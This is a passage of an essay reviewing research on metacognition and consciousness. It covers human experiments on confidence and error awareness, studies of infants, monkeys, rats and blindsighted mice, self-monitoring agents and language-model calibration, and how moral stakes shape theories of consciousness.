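Whatever its merits as an evolutionary story, the theory lacks an experiment showing that people plan better with awareness than without it when their information is equally good. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work. People found their way through mazes on a screen and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of obstacles that an efficient plan had to take into account, and of obstacles close to others they had noticed. This fits the idea that people plan with what they are aware of. But they gave their reports after finishing the maze, and planning a route may have drawn their attention to the obstacles that mattered, so the planning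 could have caused the awareness.

### One function or several

Consciousness may have several functions, as the philosopher Dylan Ludwig argued in 2023. If he is right, the metacognition hypothesis can be correct that awareness helps people judge their accuracy but wrong as a claim about what consciousness is for.

Awareness doesn't seem to help with everything. The third experiment that Thorat and Chopra rely on, by Keizer and colleagues (2015), tested whether people need awareness to link a pattern's tilt with its location. People saw two striped patches, one after the other, and responded only to the tilt of the second. If the brain has linked the first patch's tilt and location, repeating one without the other should create a conflict that slows the response. Responses slowed by 8.6 milliseconds when the first patch was visible and by 5.8 when a mask hid it, a difference that wasn't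 significant. This suggests that the link can form without awareness, though with effects this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest contribution from it.

Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness is associated most clearly with attentional control and that the evidence for metacognition is narrower. Several experiments support the link with attentional control, though most have flaws, while the case for metacognition depends mainly on GY. They left out the experiment in which hidden motion made people more accurate but no more confident, because it didn't compare conscious with unconscious use of equally good evidence.

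Their ranking depends on counting experiments. Metacognition has the better-controlled evidence, because GY's accuracy was nearly equal in the two fields, whereas the visible motion in the digit experiment was also stronger. But GY is one unusual patient, and the advantage in his sighted field could have come from a mixture of clear and unclear trials. Neither function has a clearly stronger claim, and the choice between them may matter less than it seems. According to neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, and people's claims to be aware of things draw on the same model. A model of one's own attention is metacognition in the broad sense. A brain that tracks what it is attending to and how reliable its perceptions are might gain both benefits from one system.

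Thorat and Chopra don't call either ability a function of consciousness, because awareness and the ability might both result from some third process. They also warn against reading too much into the short list. Trials in most of these experiments last a second or two, and a benefit too small to notice in that time could add up over a day of steering around obstacles and correcting mistakes.

### What people use confidence for

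A metacognitive benefit is useful only if people act on it. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments on whether people look again before deciding. In 2018, Desender and colleagues compared conditions in which people were equally accurate but differed in confidence, and found that people took a second look more often when they were less confident.

Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026), in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, changed how often people asked to see a picture again without changing the picture itself. Twenty-four people saw a striped patch for 50 milliseconds and reported whether it was vertical or horizontal by clicking inside a circle on the left or right. The circle was large on some trials and small on others, and the small one took more care to hit. They could then ask to see the patch again. After adjusting for movement time,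 they asked on 53% of trials with a large circle and 46% with a small one. Overall accuracy was about the same, though people did worse with the small circles at one of the three positions on the screen. An earlier experiment had found that people feel surer after a more demanding movement, which would explain why they asked less often after clicking in a small circle.

People also asked to look again more often after errors (60%) than after correct answers (46%), so their requests showed some insight. But the circle appeared after the patch had gone, so its size can't have changed how clearly they saw the patch. People evidently act on their confidence even when something other than their experience of the stimulus has altered it. Loretani and colleagues didn't set out to test whether awareness of the stimulus makes people better at deciding when to look again.

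Confidence also helps people learn without feedback, and awareness of their mistakes may matter here. Klein and colleagues (2007) studied the mistaken glances people make when they have to look away from a target. People corrected unreported glances more often than reported ones, but they were more accurate on the next trial after a mistake they had reported. Dali and Hester (2022) found something similar when people had to hold back a key press whenever a letter repeated. After a failure, the next chance to hold back usually involved the same letter, and people succeeded more often if they had reported the failure.

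This is the kind of benefit the metacognition hypothesis needs, since a person who knows she was wrong does better next time. But the glances people acknowledged were also larger than the ones they didn't notice, so their brains had more information about them. In the letter task, people acknowledged a mistake by pressing an extra key, which may have helped them remember the letter, whether or not awareness also helped.

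## What can metacognition show about consciousness in infants, animals and machines?

Most experiments on awareness rely on adults who can say what they saw. A baby or a macaque can't, and a computer program might produce the words whether or not it experiences anything. Some researchers therefore look for metacognition instead. Their argument has three steps:

1. In human adults, metacognition requires awareness.
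2. This creature shows metacognition.
3. So this creature is probably aware.

The first step is the requirement claim. GY's bets and the judgements about unseen digits are already evidence against it, at least if the awareness it refers to is awareness of the stimulus. The second step doesn't depend on any of the four claims, but it needs a test that can distinguish monitoring one's own performance from simply reacting to a hard task.

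The third step applies a finding about adults to a different kind of creature. The constitution claim would justify this, because if awareness consists in a certain kind of metacognition, any creature with that kind of metacognition should be aware. Without that claim, we have to assume that the creature's metacognition works like ours. We need this assumption even if the measurement claim is true, because researchers can check confidence against reports of experience only in people.

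A more modest argument treats metacognition as evidence of awareness, without assuming that one requires the other. Suppose that 80% of conscious species would pass some test of metacognition and 40% of non-conscious species would. Someone who thought a species equally likely to be conscious or not should raise the probability that it is conscious to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after it passes. If the figures were 70% and 60%, the probability would rise to only 54%. The improvement claim is enough for this argument, because it gives some reason to expect conscious creatures to pass more often. But nobody knows the two percentages, and measuring them directly would require already knowing which species are conscious.

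### Infants and young children

Few people doubt that one-year-olds consciously see things, so infants are a useful check on using metacognition to detect consciousness. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider reported in 2016 that infants of 12 and 18 months persisted longer with right choices than with wrong ones, for example when they had to remember which box held a toy. The infants' brains also produced the early error signal after wrong choices. In a related study, Goupil, Kouider and a colleague found that 20-month-olds could avoid mistakes by asking for help.

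These infants may have been judging their own accuracy, but the strength of their memories could also explain why they persisted. A child who clearly remembers the toy going into the left box will choose that box and keep searching there. A child with a faint memory will choose wrongly more often and give up sooner. Neither child needs to evaluate her choice to behave this way. Similarly, an infant with no preference for either box may turn to her parent, as infants often do when they have difficulty.

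Kim, Sodian and Proust (2020), in *12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty*, hid an object in one of three places and varied how much information the infants had about its location. The less certain the location, the longer the infants waited before searching. Their delay could reflect only uncertainty about the object, which Fleming distinguishes from confidence in one's own judgement.

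Older children can do tasks that researchers first designed for animals. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, asked children whether colours were more pink or more blue, and let them request help. The children requested help most often with the hardest colours, near the midpoint. This could show that they knew when they were unsure, or only that they had learned to request help with purple.

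The result can also depend on the test. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied what 3- and 4-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children took fairly accurate account of their own ignorance when deciding whether to tell someone else what was inside, but overestimated how much they knew when the researchers asked them directly. A child can therefore seem to have good metacognition on one test and poor metacognition on another, though there is no reason to think her awareness of the box differs. Failure on one such test is weak evidence that a creature lacks awareness.

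### Monkeys that decline and rats that wait

In 2001, Robert Hampton showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials, they could decline the test in exchange for a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the macaques' memory got worse with longer delays, they declined tests after long delays, and they stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take.

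A monkey could achieve some of this by learning to decline whenever the delay had been long. But that rule would not explain why Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take after the same delay. The monkeys also chose before the test pictures appeared, so they can't have been reacting to how difficult the pictures looked. They must have used something about the particular trial, such as how strong the memory was or whether they had been looking away when the first picture appeared.

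Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer first and then choose one of two icons, much as GY placed his bets. The "high confidence" icon brought a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the "low confidence" icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose "high" more often after correct answers than after errors. Again there is a simpler explanation, since correct answers are often quick and a monkey could learn to choose "high" after answering quickly.

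Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left if the first was stronger or right if the second was. The reward came after a delay, and the rats were willing to wait longer for it when they were more likely to be right. Learning to give up sooner on hard mixtures can't fully explain this kind of result, because a rat can be right or wrong about the same mixture. Suppose the first odour makes up 60% of a mixture, but the rat's sense of smell is noisy. On one trial the rat perceives 68%, goes left and is right. On another it perceives 47%, goes right and is wrong. Since 68% is 18 points from 50% and 47% is only 3, a rat that waits longer when its impression is further from 50% will wait longer after the correct choice.

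This tracks accuracy, and on a broad definition it is metacognition. But a brain could do it using the same signal that produced the choice, without representing itself as having made a judgement. Kepecs and colleagues themselves suggested that estimating confidence may be a basic part of making decisions. If so, it is a poor sign of anything as special as awareness.

### Does animal metacognition imply consciousness?

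Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, argues that metacognition is conscious by definition, so nobody can examine her own thoughts without being conscious of them. On this view, doing so always feels like something, such as puzzlement or having a name on the tip of the tongue, and people don't do it under general anaesthesia. Comstock concludes that an animal that really monitors its own mind must be conscious.

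Comstock is more cautious about whether any animal does. In early experiments, monkeys judged whether screens were densely or sparsely filled with dots and could skip hard ones by pressing a third key. After weeks of training, an animal might have learned to press that key whenever its arm failed to move quickly towards one of the others, in which case it would be monitoring its body rather than its mind. In later experiments, animals got feedback only after a block of about four answers, so they couldn't learn which individual responses had been rewarded. Comstock thinks simple learned associations can't explain those results.

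The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers another explanation. Suppose a monkey weakly believes both that the screen is dense and that it is sparse. It wants food and wants to avoid the pause that follows a mistake. Its urges to press the two keys conflict, so it presses neither and looks for another option. Carruthers attributes this to a "gatekeeper" that stops an animal from acting when its options are too evenly matched. On this account, the monkey has beliefs and desires about the screen but none about its own mind.

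Justin Couchman and colleagues reply that a mechanism that checks the output of other mental processes and changes the animal's strategy counts as metacognition. Comstock compares the mechanism to a thermostat, which registers the temperature without being conscious of it. The dispute is partly about words, because everyone involved could agree that the animal has this mechanism. Calling it metacognitive wouldn't show that it was conscious.

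Comstock defines metacognition as conscious, so any animal that has it must be conscious. But under this definition, researchers can't establish that an animal has metacognition until they know that the animal is conscious. Comstock proposes first identifying what accompanies conscious metacognition in people, from carefully trained self-reports to brain activity, cell types and genes, and then looking for the same profile in animals. Since nobody has such a profile yet, Comstock concludes that we can't fully justify claims of conscious metacognition in animals. Even a complete profile might describe only the human form of conscious metacognition.

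### Looking for unconscious perception in animals

Some researchers look for a contrast between conscious and unconscious perception within one species. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment in which a star appeared on one side of a screen and the reward was always on the other. Monkeys learned to go to the opposite side when the star was clearly visible. When it only flashed briefly, they chose the correct side 43.5% of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. People who hadn't seen the cue also tended to choose the wrong side, so Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

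Michel again objects that signal strength could explain the difference, since the long cues lasted 250 milliseconds and the short ones at most 33. A very brief star could be strong enough to attract the eyes but too weak for a monkey to learn a rule about it. Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling some human participants about the cues. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that many of these people then saw the brief cues and did nearly as well as with long ones, though the display hadn't changed. Michel replies that the instructions probably made people more vigilant, which would strengthen the signal in their brains.

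Michel thinks a better experiment would make the unseen cue stronger while keeping it unseen, and show that the animal then does *worse*. GY did worse with clearer gratings when he had to name the opposite position. The weakness of a signal can't explain why performance declines when the signal gets stronger. But experimenters would still need a way to tell that the stronger cue remained unseen, since the monkey can't report whether it saw the cue.

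Crump and Birch suggest gradually varying the duration of a cue to find the point where an animal's performance changes abruptly. If this happened at around 50 milliseconds in the star task, researchers could check for a similar change at the same duration in other tasks, including tests of metacognition. This would be a good test because Michel's rule that harder tasks need stronger signals predicts different thresholds for tasks of different difficulty. A shared threshold would be harder to explain by this rule, though a single unconscious bottleneck might still produce it.

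Studying animals with brain damage may be another way to tackle the problem. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) trained mice to run to a target on the left or right, or to one in the centre if neither side had a target. After the researchers removed the left primary visual cortex, mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right, as if they hadn't seen it. When there was no central target, however, they ran to the right more often if a target was there than if the screen was blank. By the researchers' criteria, 14 of 16 mice were blind on that side, and 8 of those 14 behaved as if they had blindsight.

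A mouse that runs to the centre might see nothing on the right, or it might just be unsure. Bhatla and colleagues reject the idea that the mice were unsure, partly because the mice got no reward for going to the centre when there was a target on the side. They also dimmed the right-hand target for mice with undamaged brains until those mice ran to the centre too. With no central target, these mice couldn't tell the dim target from a blank screen, so the damage did more than make the target look faint. But a mouse that sets a strict standard for going right could still have some experience of the target. Phillips raises the same objection to blindsight in people. Bhatla and colleagues call the lost vision only "putatively" conscious.

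Some researchers doubt that more experiments of this kind will be enough. In *Animal consciousness*, Hampton finds it odd that people should need consciousness to look away from a star, as in the star experiment, when they can learn grammar and skilled movements unconsciously. Hampton, whose monkeys had declined memory tests, thinks researchers first need a theory of what consciousness does. Rosenthal (2025) would also start from the best theory of human consciousness. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, Gutfreund (2024) argues that science cannot answer the question, because using human reports to validate a test for monkeys assumes that an animal that responds like a person also feels what a person feels.

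Metacognition can still be evidence that an animal is conscious without proving it. Similar behaviour produced by a similar brain is some evidence of similar experience, and this evidence is stronger for macaques than for bees. But the case for consciousness then already rests largely on the animal's resemblance to us, and metacognition adds to it.

### Machines that know when they are right

Machines lack that resemblance, so the argument depends more on theory. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness for AI systems, based on scientific theories of consciousness, and they updated their approach in 2025. Their working assumption is that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and they treat the indicators as evidence that makes it more likely. One indicator, from higher-order theories, is metacognitive monitoring that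 distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. A program with good confidence ratings might still lack this indicator, because estimating whether an answer is right is not quite the same as monitoring perception.

A program also allows experiments that nobody could do on a brain. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small artificial agents that moved around a grid, saw a noisy cue of one of two types, and reported its type by going to one of two places. On half of the trials, they also gave a confidence value between 0 and 1. Each agent had a "workspace" with four memory slots and a "self-model" that condensed information from the workspace and the agent's intended action. The answer came directly from the workspace, while the confidence value came only from the self-model. Phua trained the confidence value to predict whether the answer would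 be right.

Phua then removed the self-model from 20 trained agents:

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Chance that confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one | 92% | 50% |

Phua compares this to blindsight, but the agents' wiring guaranteed most of the result. Without the self-model, the part that produced confidence received the same input every time, so it gave almost the same value (about 0.54) whether the answer was right or wrong. Phua's test of agents with an intact self-model is more informative. Disabling their workspace also reduced the self-model's confidence to chance, so it was tracking what the workspace contained.

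The agents also resemble Fleming's prefrontal patients more than they resemble GY. The patients lost much of their insight into their answers but probably still saw the dots, whereas GY said he saw almost nothing and still had some insight. The agents had no separate way to report seeing, so their loss of useful confidence can't be treated as a loss of awareness. Phua says that the agents were never conscious. If that is right, the intact agents show that a system can judge its own accuracy well without awareness, though a theorist who equates awareness with this kind of self-monitoring would disagree.

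Another of Phua's experiments tested whether the self-model had a practical benefit. In agents without one, noise equal to 4% of the normal signal in the workspace cut accuracy to 75%. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% correct even when the noise was 50%. But they were just as robust with the self-model switched off, so self-monitoring wasn't protecting them at that moment.

Language models can also estimate their accuracy. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large models could give well-calibrated probabilities for their answers to multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Models have become far more capable since then, but better calibration alone wouldn't show that they were conscious.

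A system that is right 70% of the time and always gives its confidence as 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model whose confidence does distinguish them might only have learned which questions are hard, for example that it usually gets the lengths of obscure rivers wrong. Researchers face the same alternative explanation with monkeys. To test it in a model, they could train a separate program to predict the model's mistakes from the questions alone. If that program did as well as the model's own confidence, there would be no need to suppose that the model was monitoring itself.

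Developers can also train a system to give accurate probabilities directly, as Phua did. A weather service's "70% chance of rain" can be accurate without the forecasting program feeling any doubt. Language models learn from human writing, so they may write "I'm not sure" simply because people write it in similar situations.

If researchers ruled all of this out and found a model that did monitor its own processing, it would have self-monitoring, one of the two kinds of conscious processing that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider defined in 2017. This would show that it had experiences only if their definition captures them. The model also wouldn't necessarily be much like a person. In a commentary on an Anthropic report, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite the lack of a body and of a lasting memory of events as reasons for caution about parallels with the human mind.

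### When the answer matters morally

Tests of consciousness in animals and machines also have moral consequences, which may influence which theories people accept. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor gives the example of Fleming and Michel's planning theory, which implies that most fish have no conscious vision. That conclusion suits people who eat fish. Since no experiment can prove what it is like to be a fish, Mazor worries that theories may succeed partly because they justify what people already do. In one experiment that Mazor cites, people attributed fewer mental capacities to cows and sheep when they expected to eat meat afterwards than when they expected to eat fruit.

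Mazor sees a similar risk with AI. Theories that only living things can be conscious gained support around the time people began to worry about the moral consequences of conscious machines. Mazor accepts that there may be good reasons for these theories. An appealing conclusion is a reason to look carefully at how people choose their criteria for consciousness, though it isn't evidence that a theory is false. For example, someone who would rather not worry about animals can demand a spoken report, while someone who wants to believe that a chatbot has feelings can accept its reports too easily.

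Hampton recommends different standards of evidence for moral and scientific questions. It is reasonable to treat a yelping dog as suffering while asking for stricter evidence before building a theory on that assumption.
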